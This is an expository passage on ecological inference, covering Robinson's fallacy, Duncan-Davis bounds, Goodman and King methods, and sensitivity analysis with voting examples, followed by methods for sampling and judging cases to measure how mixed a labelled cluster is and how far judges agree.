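The census counted 4,000 illiterate Black residents, but the totals alone would allow any number from zero to 76,000, because the other three cells can always adjust to match. The correlation across divisions depends only on the totals, while the correlation among individuals depends on the cells. The same correlation across divisions is therefore compatible with many correlations among individuals.

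### Why larger areas gave higher correlations

The correlation rose from 0.773 to 0.946 when Robinson combined the states into divisions, although the people were the same. Robinson explained this with an equation that splits the individual correlation $r$ into a part between areas and a part within them:

$$r = \eta_X\eta_Y\,r_e + \sqrt{1-\eta_X^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_Y^2}\;r_w.$$

Here $r_e$ is the ecological correlation, $r_w$ is the average correlation within areas, and $\eta_X^2$ and $\eta_Y^2$ are the shares of the variance in each trait that lie between areas. Suppose both shares are a tenth, the ecological correlation is 0.95 and the correlation within areas is 0.12. Then the individual correlation is $0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.12 = 0.203$. The ecological correlation is close to its maximum, but its weight in the sum is only a tenth.

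Merging areas affects the ecological correlation in two ways. The merged areas are more alike, so less of the variance lies between them, which raises the ecological correlation. Each merged area is also more varied inside, so the correlation within areas rises, which lowers the ecological correlation. Robinson found that the first effect is considerably stronger. Roughly speaking, merging averages out the local peculiarities that scatter states around a trend and leaves the broad regional differences.

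In 1934, C. E. Gehlke and Katherine Biehl noticed that correlations in census data tended to rise when small areas were merged into larger ones. Redrawing the boundaries without changing the size of the areas can also alter the correlation. A very high correlation across a few large regions is therefore no better evidence about individuals than a modest one across many small areas.

### Ignoring the area is also a mistake

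Robinson concluded that ecological correlations can't substitute for individual ones. Many researchers went further and ignored areas altogether. In *Revisiting Robinson*, Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009) reanalyzed the 1930 census with a multilevel model, which estimates the effects of a person's own characteristics and of their state at the same time.

States differed substantially in illiteracy even after the model allowed for how many Black, immigrant and native White residents they had. Illiteracy was higher among both Black and White people in states whose laws segregated the schools, and the effect was strongest for Black people. The link between illiteracy and a person's own race or birthplace was also considerably weaker once the model allowed for differences between states. Subramanian and colleagues call ignoring such differences between places the "individualistic fallacy".

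They do not dispute Robinson's arithmetic, which Subramanian calls "flawless" in an article from Harvard Medical School. In the same article, the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh blames readers for taking Robinson to mean that only individual data are worth analyzing.

The segregation laws were concentrated in the South, which differed from the rest of the country in many other ways, so it's hard to know how much of the illiteracy the laws caused. But where people lived clearly mattered as well as who they were, and this is also why ecological inference is difficult.

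### What the totals rule out

In one area, let $x$ be the share of people who are type A and $y$ the share of everyone who approves of some proposal. Let $a$ and $b$ be the unknown approval rates among type A and type B. Then

$$y = xa + (1-x)b.$$

This is the accounting identity. It's the same weighted average that produces a pooled rate, except that now the total is known and the subgroup rates are not. Solving for $a$ gives

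$$a = \frac{y-(1-x)b}{x}.$$

Type A's approval is highest if nobody of type B approves ($b=0$) and lowest if everybody of type B does ($b=1$). It also has to lie between 0 and 1, so

$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{y-(1-x)}{x}\right)\ \le\ a\ \le\ \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{y}{x}\right).$$

Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis published these bounds in 1953. They assume nothing about how people behave. Two examples show how much they can vary:

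| Type A's share | Overall approval | Type A's approval | Type B's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 0% to 100% | 43% to 86% |
| 80% | 90% | 87.5% to 100% | 50% to 100% |

In the first area, we can't infer anything about type A from the totals. In the second, only 10% of people disapprove. Even if all of them are type A, they make up an eighth of type A, so at least 87.5% of type A must approve.

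Totals for smaller areas can narrow the bounds considerably. Suppose the first area is a town of 1,000 people, with 300 of type A and 600 who approve. These totals alone allow anywhere from 0% to 100% of the people of type A to approve. Now suppose the town has two districts. The north has 300 people, of whom 270 are type A and 240 approve. Only 30 people there are type B, so between 210 and 240 of those who approve are type A. The south has the other 30 people of type A, and anywhere from none to all of them might approve. Across the town, between 210 and 270 of the 300 people of type A approve, or 70% to 90%.

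This works because the two types mostly live in different districts. If every district had the same mix and the same approval rate as the town, the district totals would add no information to the town's totals.

### Goodman's regression

To get a single estimate, an analyst has to assume something about how the areas are related. Leo Goodman described the simplest method in 1953. If type A's approval rate is the same everywhere, and so is type B's, the accounting identity becomes the equation of a straight line:

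$$y = b + (a-b)\,x.$$

The analyst plots each area's approval against its share of type A, fits a line and extends it to $x=0$ and $x=1$. The line's height at $x=0$ estimates type B's approval, and its height at $x=1$ estimates type A's.

The rates don't really have to be identical everywhere. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, show that it's enough if each type's average rate is unrelated to the area's mix of types and to its population. That is still a strong assumption, and Goodman warned against taking it for granted. Here is what can happen when it fails in two precincts of equal size:

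| | Precinct 1 | Precinct 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A's share | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Approval among type A | 60% | 80% | 76% |
| Approval among type B | 20% | 40% | 24% |
| Overall approval | 28% | 72% | 50% |

Both types are more favorable in precinct 2, where type A is the majority. An analyst who knows only the first and last rows would see approval rise by 44 points as type A's share rises by 60 points. Extending that trend to precincts made up entirely of one type gives 87% approval for type A and 13% for type B. This puts the gap between the types at 73 points, but the true gap is 52.

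The totals don't reveal this error, because both estimates fall within the bounds for the two precincts together, which are 52% to 92% for type A and 8% to 48% for type B.

Regression is also unreliable when no area is close to all type A, because the analyst must extend the line far beyond the data. The estimate may then be impossible, such as a negative share of voters. A single unusual area can also tilt the line. Kuriwaki and McCartan simulated 20 precincts in which few people were type A and about 51% of those people approved. Regression estimated that rate almost perfectly. They then added one precinct where 90% of the population was type A and every type A person approved. The true rate rose only to 53%, but the new estimate was more than 40 points off.

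### King's model

The political scientist Gary King combined regression with the bounds in a 1997 book, *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*. In any one area, the accounting identity links the two unknown rates. If type A makes up 30% of an area with 60% approval, and half of type A approves, then about 64% of type B must approve. Each possible rate for type A implies exactly one rate for type B, so the possible pairs form a line.

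King's model treats each area's pair of rates as a random draw from one bell-shaped distribution, cut off so that both rates stay between 0% and 100%. It fits this distribution to all the areas' totals, uses it to estimate which part of each area's line is most likely, and averages the results. This gives an estimate for each area and one overall, and none falls outside the possible range.

In King's model, the distribution is the same whatever an area's mix of types. Kuriwaki and McCartan point out that the model therefore relies on the same assumption as Goodman's regression. King's model often makes better use of limited data when the assumption is true, but it can't correct the error when the assumption is false. In the simulation with the unusual precinct, it did only slightly better than regression.

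### Comparing similar areas

A weaker assumption is that, among otherwise similar areas, each type's rate is unrelated to the mix of types. McCartan and Kuriwaki (2026) illustrate the difference with voting in *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data*. Without further information about the areas, an analyst has to assume that White voters in Seattle have the same preferences, on average, as White voters in a heavily Republican part of rural Georgia. With information about income, education and population density, the analyst only has to assume this about places that are similar in those respects.

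If $z$ stands for the known characteristics of an area, the expected approval there is

$$x\,f_A(z) + (1-x)\,f_B(z),$$

where $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the average rates for each type in areas with those characteristics. The analyst estimates these two functions by regression and predicts what approval would be in each area if everyone there were type A. Averaging the predictions, with more weight on areas where more people of type A live, gives the estimate for type A.

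McCartan and Kuriwaki let the characteristics have nonlinear and interacting effects, and add a correction that weights some of the regression's errors more heavily. The weights depend on how the mix of types varies among similar areas. The estimate will be close to the truth in a large enough dataset if the assumption about similar areas holds and either the regression or the weights are right.

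The method was tested on 1,759 precincts around Miami, where registration records list each voter's race and party. The task was to estimate the share of each racial group registered as Republican. Regression without additional information gave estimates 9 percentage points too high for both White and Hispanic voters, and negative shares for Black and Asian voters. With 16 precinct characteristics, plus county and subdivision, the error fell to 2 points for White voters, 2.5 for Black voters and 0.4 for Hispanic voters.

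Miami is a favorable case because the most important missing fact was easy to guess and measure. Cuban Americans are more Republican than other Hispanic voters, and the census records where they live. In tracts where most Hispanic voters were of Cuban origin, 40% of Hispanic voters had registered as Republican, compared with 24% elsewhere.

Comparing groups that share more characteristics doesn't always improve the estimate. An analyst studying race and voting in the South might compare counties where similar shares of the population were enslaved in 1860. But that share predicts a county's racial makeup today so well that the counties being compared would hardly differ racially, and regression needs those differences to estimate how voting varies with race.

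### How much an omitted cause could matter

No one can be sure that they have included every relevant characteristic. McCartan and Kuriwaki therefore adapted a method from causal research that limits how much damage an omitted one could do:

$$|\text{bias}| \le \rho\, S\, C_\gamma\, C_\alpha.$$

The analyst can calculate $S$, a scaling factor, from the data. $C_\gamma$ measures how much of the remaining variation in the outcome the omitted characteristic would explain, and $C_\alpha$ roughly measures how closely it is related to the mix of types. The last term, $\rho$, is a correlation that can't exceed 1, so setting it to 1 gives the worst case. For example, if $S = 1$, $C_\gamma = 0.3$ and $C_\alpha = 0.4$, the bias is at most 12 points.

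The analyst still has to judge which values are realistic. One way is to leave out each known characteristic in turn and see how strong an omitted cause it would have been. Another is to calculate how strong an omitted cause would have to be to explain away the whole result, and ask whether any plausible candidate is that strong.

### Assuming only a direction

Sometimes an analyst knows which way people's surroundings influence them, but not by how much. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues, 2025) shows how to use that knowledge. It compares Goodman's regression with the neighborhood model, which assumes that type A and type B behave identically within each area. In the two-precinct example, the neighborhood model would put approval at 28% for both types in precinct 1 and 72% for both in precinct 2. Since most of type A lives in precinct 2, the model would put overall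 approval at 63% for type A and 37% for type B.

Let $D$ be the true gap between type A and type B. The errors of the two methods are

$$D_{\text{regression}} - D = \frac{\delta_W}{V_{\text{areas}}}, \qquad D_{\text{neighborhood}} - D = -\frac{\delta_B}{V_{\text{people}}}.$$

The term $\delta_W$ is positive if people of the same type approve more where type A is more common. The term $\delta_B$ is positive if type A approves more than type B within the same area. $V_{\text{areas}}$ is the variance of type A's share across areas, and $V_{\text{people}}$ is the variance of type across individuals. Both variances are positive, so the signs of $\delta_W$ and $\delta_B$ determine which way each method errs.

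If the two terms have the same sign, which Elzayn and colleagues call contextual reinforcement, the true gap must lie between the two estimates. In the two-precinct example, both terms are positive, and the true gap of 52 points lies between the neighborhood model's estimate of 26 and regression's estimate of 73.

Elzayn and colleagues applied this to Covid-19 vaccination in 3,115 US counties at the end of 2021 to estimate the difference in vaccination rate between Republicans and other voters.

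| Assumption | Republican rate minus the rate for others |
|---|---|
| None (bounds only) | −77.4 to +52.8 points |
| Within a county, Republicans are no more likely to be vaccinated | −77.4 to −5.5 |
| People of the same party are no more likely to be vaccinated in more Republican counties | −47.9 to +52.8 |
| Contextual reinforcement | −47.9 to −5.5 |

Reinforcement is plausible here because skeptical residents can influence their neighbors and elect officials who oppose vaccine mandates. Elzayn and colleagues also checked for it in health records linked to party registration for about 1.3 million people. In similar counties, Republicans were less likely than Democrats to be vaccinated, and members of both parties were less likely to be vaccinated in more Republican counties. The people in these records may not be typical of the country, but the check required only the direction of the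 two differences.

The interval is still wide, and its endpoints are less exact than they look because the accounting identity doesn't strictly hold. The vaccination figures cover all residents of a county, while the Republican share covers only those who voted.

The assumption of reinforcement can also be false. In Robinson's data, immigrants were more likely to be illiterate than people born in the country, but among people of the same origin, those in divisions with many immigrants were less likely to be illiterate, so the two terms have opposite signs. An analyst who assumed reinforcement would have wrongly concluded that immigrants were more literate than people born in the country.

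### The Wallace vote

Analysts rarely find out how far off their estimates were. Kuriwaki and McCartan looked at three cases in which other evidence supplies the answer.

In the 1968 presidential election, the segregationist George Wallace won more than a third of the vote in the former Confederate states. In South Carolina, he did worse in counties with more Black residents. In North Carolina he did better in such counties, so a regression line would suggest that Black voters favored him. But in a survey of the former Confederacy, only 0.3% of Black voters said they had voted for him. White voters in North Carolina were more likely to support him where more Black people lived.

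The outcome here is Wallace's share of all adults, including those who didn't vote, and turnout was lower among Black people. This affects the size of the estimates but can't explain why the two states' results point in opposite directions. Someone with only South Carolina's totals would have drawn the right conclusion using an assumption that did not hold in the neighboring state.

Even after adding information on income, education, farming and state for 11 Southern states, the estimated difference between White and other voters still had the wrong sign, by about 10 points. But the sensitivity analysis clearly showed that the estimate was unreliable. Leaving out the state alone could have produced a bias of nearly 100 points, and an omitted cause a tenth as powerful would be enough to reverse the result.

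### Party registration in North Carolina

North Carolina's voter records list the race and party of 5.1 million people. Kuriwaki and McCartan totaled these records by precinct, ran each method without the individual records, and compared the estimates with the true figures. The count model in the table is a popular method that Ori Rosen and colleagues designed for more than two parties or racial groups.

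| Registered as Democrats | White | Black | Gap (points) | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 19.5% | 73.8% | 54.3 | 33.2% |
| Goodman's regression | 17.5% | 84.8% | 67.3 | 8.1% |
| King's model | 13.8% | 85.8% | 72.0 | 85.9% |
| Count model | 17.8% | 83.3% | 65.5 | 12.3% |
| With characteristics of the precincts | 17.6% | 84.2% | 66.6 | 28.7% |

Every method found that Black voters were far more Democratic than White voters, but exaggerated the gap by at least 11 points. King's model estimated the gap at 72 points instead of 54, because it underestimated the Democratic share of White voters by 6 points and overestimated that of Black voters by 12. Its standard error for Black voters was only half a point, so an analyst who relied on it would have been very confident in a wrong estimate.

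Including the precincts' education, age, income, density and distance from a city brought the estimated gap about 5 points closer to the truth than King's model did, but less than 1 point closer than plain regression. Kuriwaki and McCartan suggest that precincts at similar distances from a city don't differ enough in racial makeup for the extra information to help much. The extra information helped far more with Hispanic voters, who make up no more than 27% of any precinct. The other methods had to extrapolate far beyond the data, and King's estimate was 78 points above Goodman's. Those two methods share an assumption, so neither estimate is believable when they disagree that much.

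The count model came closest on the gap between Black and White voters, but its estimates can change a lot when the party categories change. The figures in the table include Libertarians, who are 0.6% of voters, in a larger category. When Kuriwaki and McCartan gave them their own category, the model's estimate for Black Democrats fell from 83% to 42%.

These errors matter because American courts use ecological inference to decide whether voting is racially polarized, which can require a state to redraw its districts. In North Carolina, the conclusion survives. Leaving out any one of the known characteristics would have changed the estimated gap by less than 10 points, so an omitted cause would have to be implausibly strong to eliminate the gap. But the actual error was about 10 points, so the known characteristics slightly understated how wrong the estimate could be. An error of that size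 could matter a lot in a place where the true gap was only 10 points.

Estimates for single precincts tend to be less accurate than statewide ones. Justin de Benedictis-Kessner compared several methods with voter records in five states and found an average precinct-level error of about 15 points for King's model and the count model, and 68 points for Goodman's regression. In individual Miami precincts, McCartan and Kuriwaki's method was typically off by 7 points for White voters and 14 for Asian voters.

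### Ticket splitting

A ticket splitter votes for one party's candidate for president and another party's candidate for a different office. Ordinary election results give only the totals for each office, but for 2020 Kuriwaki and McCartan had anonymous records of individual ballots from parts of 63 congressional districts. About 5% of people who voted for Joe Biden or Donald Trump chose the opposite party's candidate for the House of Representatives.

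In part of Wisconsin's 8th district, 16% of Biden's voters supported the Republican Mike Gallagher. Regression gave an estimate of 9%, and it also implied that 102% of Trump's voters had supported Gallagher.

Most of the methods underestimated ticket splitting across the 63 districts, typically by two or three points. That error is small in absolute terms, but it could miss half of all ticket splitters. An older method by Søren Thomsen, which assumes that voters' underlying preferences for the two offices follow a bell-shaped distribution, had the smallest average error. Its estimates were still too low on the whole, and the version tested can't use any other information about the precincts. Adding such information to regression helped only modestly, partly because most of it described whole counties.

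### Why the methods exaggerate

Exaggerating the racial gap and underestimating the number of ticket splitters are the same kind of error, because both make two types of voter look more different than they were.

The cause is the same as in the two-precinct example, where people lean toward the majority around them. Black voters in North Carolina were more Democratic in heavily Black precincts than in mixed ones. Regression estimates how all Black voters behave by extending a line toward a precinct that is entirely Black, and the heavily Black precincts have the most influence on where that line ends. But most Black voters live in more mixed places. Similarly, both Biden's and Trump's voters were least likely to split their tickets in precincts where nearly everyone voted for their candidate, so both ends of the line depend on unusually loyal voters.

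Extra information about the precincts doesn't easily remove this error. If people's behavior depends on the mix of types in their precinct, the analyst would have to compare precincts with the same mix, and a line can't be fitted when the mix doesn't vary.

The error doesn't always run in that direction, however. White voters in North Carolina in 1968 moved away from the preferences of their Black neighbors, which hid the real gap and even made it appear reversed. An analyst who expects people to resemble their neighbors can treat a regression estimate of the gap as probably too large. If people react against their neighbors, the estimate will be too small or have the wrong sign.

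### An order of work

A sensible first step is to calculate the bounds for the smallest areas that have totals. The bounds will often be too wide to settle the question, but if they are narrow enough, they settle it without relying on assumptions that someone could dispute.

If they are too wide, the next step is to state the assumption as a claim about people, such as "White voters in mostly White counties support Wallace as much as White voters elsewhere." Somebody who knows the place can then say whether the claim is believable and, if it isn't, in which direction it is likely to be wrong. If people know only the direction, it's better to report an interval, as Elzayn and colleagues did, than a single number.

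An estimate is worth making only then, preferably using the areas' other characteristics and more than one method. An estimate outside the bounds suggests that the assumption is wrong, at least when there are many areas. Replacing a negative share with zero hides the problem without correcting it. An estimate inside the bounds can still be wrong by 20 points, as in the two-precinct example, so it should come with a sensitivity analysis.

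Individual records are worth looking for even when they cover only some of the people. A survey of Southern voters was enough to reject what North Carolina's totals suggested about Wallace, and health records that weren't representative of the country were enough to check two signs.

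## Sampling cases to measure how mixed a group is

If the cases behind a group label are still available, sampling them can replace many of the assumptions needed to estimate the mix from totals. A few dozen cases are often enough to show that a group is badly mixed, but a careless choice of cases or judges can make almost any label look right.

### Drawing and judging the sample

The first step is to define a misfit case in writing before looking at any cases. Suppose a cluster of customer messages has the label "complaints about late deliveries", and one message complains about a late delivery but mostly praises the driver. Someone who waits until after reading such messages to decide whether they fit can settle every doubtful one in the label's favor. The definition should also state how many judges must reject the label for a case to count as a misfit, such as three out of five.

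The cases should then come from the whole group at random. The messages nearest the center of a cluster show most clearly what it is about, but reading only those can miss the cases that don't fit. Suppose 50 of a cluster's 1,000 messages are misfits, all in the half farthest from the center. Someone could read the 500 most central messages without finding any of them, while 59 random messages would include at least one about 95% of the time. Reading the strangest messages is a good way to find misfits, but it exaggerates how common they are. An auditor can read those too, as long as only the random cases go into the estimate.

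The judges shouldn't know the group label, since people tend to accept a plausible label that someone else proposes. If 5% of the cases are misfits and seeing the label makes judges overlook half of them, the judges will find no misfits in a sample of 59 about 22% of the time instead of 5%. Mixing in cases from other groups makes it harder for judges to guess the label.

*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) describes a careful version of this procedure. Three psychology students rated questionnaire items without seeing how language models had answered them or how the analysis had grouped them. They first practiced on 20 items, which the researchers left out of the results. All three rated the items in the same random order. A separate order for each student would have been slightly better, because students who reach the same items when tired may make the same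 mistakes.

Reviewers can't always be shielded from all relevant information. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a study of AI agents that repair visual software, a second reviewer annotated 32 records of the agents' work without seeing the first reviewer's annotations. But the second reviewer had already seen summaries of earlier results and some selected examples. The paper disclosed this, so readers can allow for it.

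### How many cases to draw

If a share $s$ of a large group are misfit cases, the chance that $n$ random cases include none is $(1-s)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this must be no more than 0.05, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-s)}.$$

| Share of misfit cases | Result of the formula | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.4 | 14 |
| 5% | 58.4 | 59 |
| 1% | 298.1 | 299 |

Vets use the same calculation to check herds for disease. GOV.SI's *Statisticna tabela*, a Slovenian government table, gives the same three numbers for very large herds. The size of the group hardly matters unless the group is small. Detecting a disease that affects 5% of animals takes 59 tests whether there are 10,000 animals or a million. If the disease affects 2%, detecting it takes 149 tests in a very large herd but only 129 in a herd of 500, because each healthy animal ruled out raises the infected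 share of those left.

The auditor has to choose in advance what share of misfits to look for. LibreTexts' *Sampling to Detect Disease* recommends basing the share on knowledge of the disease, including earlier tests. For example, if tuberculosis has typically affected 5% to 10% of the cattle in infected herds, those figures are a sensible starting point. For a new cluster, the auditor could similarly start from the misfit rates in clusters already checked.

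These sample sizes assume that judges recognize every misfit case they see. If they recognize only a share $d$ of them, the chance of detecting at least one is

$$1-(1-sd)^n,$$

a formula that Ausvet's *Important formulae for surveillance* gives for imperfect medical tests. According to APHIS, the animal health service of the US Department of Agriculture, detecting a disease that affects 10% of animals takes 33 animals if the test catches 86% of infections. A perfect test would need 29. Poor judges increase the number much more. If they notice only 60% of misfit cases, the share of degenerative joint disease that carried the right label in MURA, finding a misfit rate of 5% takes 99 cases instead of 59.

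Judges can also wrongly reject cases that fit the label. If they reject 2% of such cases, about 70% of 59-case samples from a group where every case fits will contain at least one wrong rejection. So more judges should review a rejected case before anyone drops the label.

### When the sample contains no misfit cases

The same formula gives an upper bound when every case in the sample fits. The bound is the share of misfit cases at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time, so $(1-s)^n = 0.05$. For small $s$, $\ln(1-s)$ is close to $-s$, and therefore

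$$s \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 100 clean cases the bound is about 3%, and with 300 it is about 1%. The approximation is slightly too high for small samples. With 20 cases it gives 15%, but the exact bound is 13.9%.

A clean sample doesn't show that the group is pure. If a cluster of 10,000 documents contained nearly 500 misfit cases, a random sample of 59 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time. When misfit cases are rare but dangerous, like untreated collapsed lungs in a large collection of X-rays, even an upper bound of 1% on their share of the group may not be reassuring.

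The chance that the group has fewer misfit cases than the bound depends on what such groups are usually like, so it isn't necessarily 95%. Suppose 90% of the clusters that a program produces contain 5% misfit cases and the other 10% contain none. If an auditor checks 59 cases from each cluster, about 30% of the clusters in which the auditor finds no misfits will still be mixed, because most clusters were mixed to begin with.

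A sample that contains misfit cases gives only a rough estimate of how common they are. If 3 of 59 sampled cases are misfits, the estimated rate is about 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1% to 14%.

### Separating case differences from judge disagreement

A sample can contain no misfit cases by majority vote even though two judges in five reject every case in it. To find out whether the cases differ or the judges disagree, the auditor needs at least two verdicts on each case. Let $\sigma_B^2$ and $\sigma_W^2$ stand for the between-case and within-case variance in a large pool of judges. If $K$ judges, drawn at random from the pool, assess each case, the variance of the case averages is

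$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar Y_j) = \sigma_B^2 + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{K}.$$

As the auditor adds judges per case, the within-case part of the variance in the case averages shrinks, but the between-case part doesn't. At 60% approval, the total variance of individual verdicts is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. With five judges per case, the case averages have a variance of $0.24/5 = 0.048$ if all the variation is within cases, and 0.24 if it is all between them.

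A variance of 0.048 still looks like a lot. If every case has a true approval rate of 60%, all five random judges will approve about 8% of the cases, and at least four will reject about 9%. Someone who reads these results one by one could easily conclude that some cases are clearly good and others clearly bad, even though they all have the same true approval rate.

The auditor can estimate both terms from vote counts. Suppose five judges assess each of 100 cases:

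| Judges who approved | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 15 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

1. **Find the pooled rate.** The judges gave 300 approvals out of 500, or 60%.
2. **Estimate the within-case variance.** For a case with approval rate $\hat p$, calculate $\hat p(1-\hat p) \times K/(K-1)$. The last factor corrects for the fact that a few judges tend to show less variation than the whole pool. This gives 0.2 for each of the 30 cases with one or four approvals, 0.3 for each of the 25 with two or three, and zero for the rest. The average is 0.135.
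3. **Find the variance of the case averages.** It is 0.132.
4. **Subtract.** The between-case variance is $0.132 - 0.135/5 = 0.105$.

So about 56% of the variance is within cases and 44% between them.

Sometimes a simple calculation from the vote counts is enough to show that a group is mixed. *Harmless label noise and informative soft-labels in supervised classification* (Ahfock and McLachlan, 2021) reports the votes of seven clinicians who classified 76 colonoscopy videos as malignant or benign. All seven voted "malignant" on 32 videos and "benign" on four. If the videos were all alike and the clinicians voted independently, each vote would need an 88% chance of being "malignant" to produce 32 unanimous "malignant" verdicts. The chance of seven "benign" votes on a video would then be less than one in a million, so the videos must differ.

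The two variances also show how far to trust the average for a single case. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that gives each source of variation its own term and divides it by the number of judges or tasks in the average. In its simplest form, the reliability of a case average is

$$\frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_W^2/K}.$$

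This is the share of the variation in case averages that reflects real differences between cases. In the example it is 0.44 with one judge and 0.80 with five.

### Asking the same judge twice

The within-case variance includes both settled differences between judges and random error, which only repeat judgments can separate. Let $q_{ij}$ be the chance that judge $i$ approves case $j$ on a given occasion. For each case,

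$$p_j(1-p_j) = \operatorname{E}_i[\,q_{ij}(1-q_{ij})\,] + \operatorname{Var}_i(q_{ij}).$$

The first term on the right is random error, and the second is settled disagreement. Random error is therefore half the rate at which judges contradict themselves, just as the total within-case variance is half the rate at which two different judges disagree.

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowdworkers judge 200 texts, 50 for each of four tasks, and judge them again two weeks later. Overall, the workers repeated their own answers 74.2% of the time and agreed with one another 66.7% of the time. When judging whether a text was offensive, they repeated their own answers 74.4% of the time and agreed with one another 68.3% of the time. Halving the rates at which they contradicted themselves and disagreed with one another about offensiveness gives a variance of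 about 0.128 from random error, out of a total within-case variance of 0.159. Random error would then account for roughly 80% of what looks like disagreement between people.

That share would probably be different in a random sample of texts, because Abercrombie and colleagues chose texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Some workers may also have changed their minds in two weeks, which the calculation counts as error.

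Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that repeat judgments would also show why people disagree. They expected each worker to judge subjective texts consistently and ambiguous ones inconsistently. Two experts sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but these labels didn't predict how consistent the workers had been. The experts' agreement on the labels was also low, with a kappa between 0.02 and 0.47 across the tasks, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The result is therefore weak evidence for or against the theory.

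Other judges are more consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of pairs of responses on a five-point scale. They agreed poorly about similarity in meaning, with a chance-corrected score of 0.33. But when they rated some pairs again much later, with the responses in reverse order, 19 of 24 ratings were identical and the other five differed by one point. This suggests that the raters had different but stable standards, though 24 repeats is a small sample and the repeat figures don't correct for chance.

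Consistency can also vary by category. *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026) had annotators mark errors in machine-written descriptions of video clips and later mark some of them again. For the Italian descriptions, kappa between the two rounds was 0.66 for English phrasing but 0.19 for missing names. An audit by these annotators would measure the first kind of error much more reliably than the second.

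A changed answer can be part of a pattern rather than a random slip. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) compared three readings of each of three Sumerian myths by one expert, made five weeks to ten months apart. The expert divided the stories in much the same places each time (kappa of 0.47 to 0.73) but often gave the segments different labels (kappa of 0.17 to 0.29). In two of the myths, the same label often began one step earlier or later. For example, the expert seemed unsure where "disruption" ended and "negotiation" began. Clearer definitions might fix this. The study covered only one reader, so the pattern may not be typical.

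The language models that Shvets tested repeated their labels more consistently, with kappas of 0.50 to 0.85, but their runs were almost simultaneous. Running a model ten times shows how stable its answers are, but it doesn't provide ten judges, because all ten runs can make the same mistake.

The interval between repeat judgments should be long enough for people to forget their first answers. Abercrombie and colleagues found two studies that varied the interval, and in both, people were less consistent when it was longer. They also found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported repeat judgments by the same people, so most published measures of disagreement mix differences of opinion with error.

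### A measure of cluster heterogeneity

Esfandiari, Mirrokni and colleagues (2021), in *Label differential privacy via clustering*, needed to measure how mixed a cluster is because they wanted to release training data without revealing anyone's true label, such as whether a patient has a disease. Their method sometimes replaces a person's label with a random one drawn from the labels in that person's cluster. This does little harm if everyone in the cluster had about the same chance of each label.

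They define cluster heterogeneity as

$$\phi = \operatorname{E}\Big[\sum_y \big|\,p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid c_x)\,\big|\Big],$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the chance that case $x$ has label $y$, and $p(y \mid c_x)$ is the chance of that label in the whole cluster. They call this the average total variation distance, though the usual definition of that distance is half as large.

Take three clusters with 60% approval:

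| Cluster | $\phi$ | Between-case variance |
|---|---|---|
| Every case has 60% approval | 0 | 0 |
| Half the cases have 80% approval and half have 40% | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 60% of cases have unanimous approval and 40% unanimous rejection | 0.96 | 0.24 |

In the last cluster, an approved case differs from the cluster's rates by $|1-0.6| + |0-0.4| = 0.8$, and a rejected case by $|0-0.6| + |1-0.4| = 1.2$. The average is $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 1.2 = 0.96$. When the method replaced a rejected case's label, the new label would be "yes" 60% of the time, even though every judge had said no.

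Heterogeneity counts moderate differences more heavily than variance does, because it doesn't square them. In the middle cluster, $\phi$ is 42% of the maximum possible at 60% approval, while the between-case variance is 17% of its maximum. Heterogeneity is the more natural measure of how far a group's rate is from the rates of its cases.

However, $\phi$ is harder to estimate because its definition uses true chances, and an auditor has only a few votes per case. With five judges, the first cluster would appear to have a heterogeneity of about 0.33, although its true value is zero. With one judge per case, all three clusters would appear to have the maximum of 0.96. The variance calculation can subtract the effect of having few judges, but $\phi$ has no equally simple correction.

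### What agreement coefficients miss

Researchers usually report judge disagreement as an agreement coefficient. The most common ones have the form that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives for kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1-P_e}.$$

In Fleiss' version, which allows more than two judges, $P_o$ is how often pairs of judges agree on the same case, and $P_e$ is how often they would agree by chance, given how common each verdict is. In the example with 100 cases, $P_o$ is 0.73 and $P_e$ is $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$, so kappa is 0.44. For yes-or-no verdicts, kappa equals the share of the variance that comes from differences between cases, which here is $0.105/0.24$.

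Even good judges can therefore have a low kappa if the group is uniform. Suppose every case fits the label and each judge makes a random mistake 5% of the time. Pairs of judges agree on 90.5% of the cases, but chance would produce the same agreement, so kappa is about zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that people generally consider values above 0.6 acceptable. An auditor who applied that threshold here would reject the results, even though kappa is low because every case fits the label.

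Coefficients also don't identify who disagrees. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a chance-corrected agreement score for three annotators fell from 0.62 in one round to 0.22 in the next, when a new annotator joined. The new annotator marked 66.7% of the items as stigmatizing, while the other two marked 30.0% and 24.7%. These rates are a reason to talk first to the new annotator, who may have misunderstood the instructions or noticed something the others missed. Someone who saw only the 0.22 might attribute the disagreement to the texts instead.

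A coefficient also doesn't show whether disagreement is scattered or divides the judges into camps. In simulations from *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026), agreement scores for image annotation rose with each added annotator, though only slightly after six to eight. But opposing camps of similar size lowered the scores even with more annotators. The auditor needs each judge's row of verdicts to see such camps.

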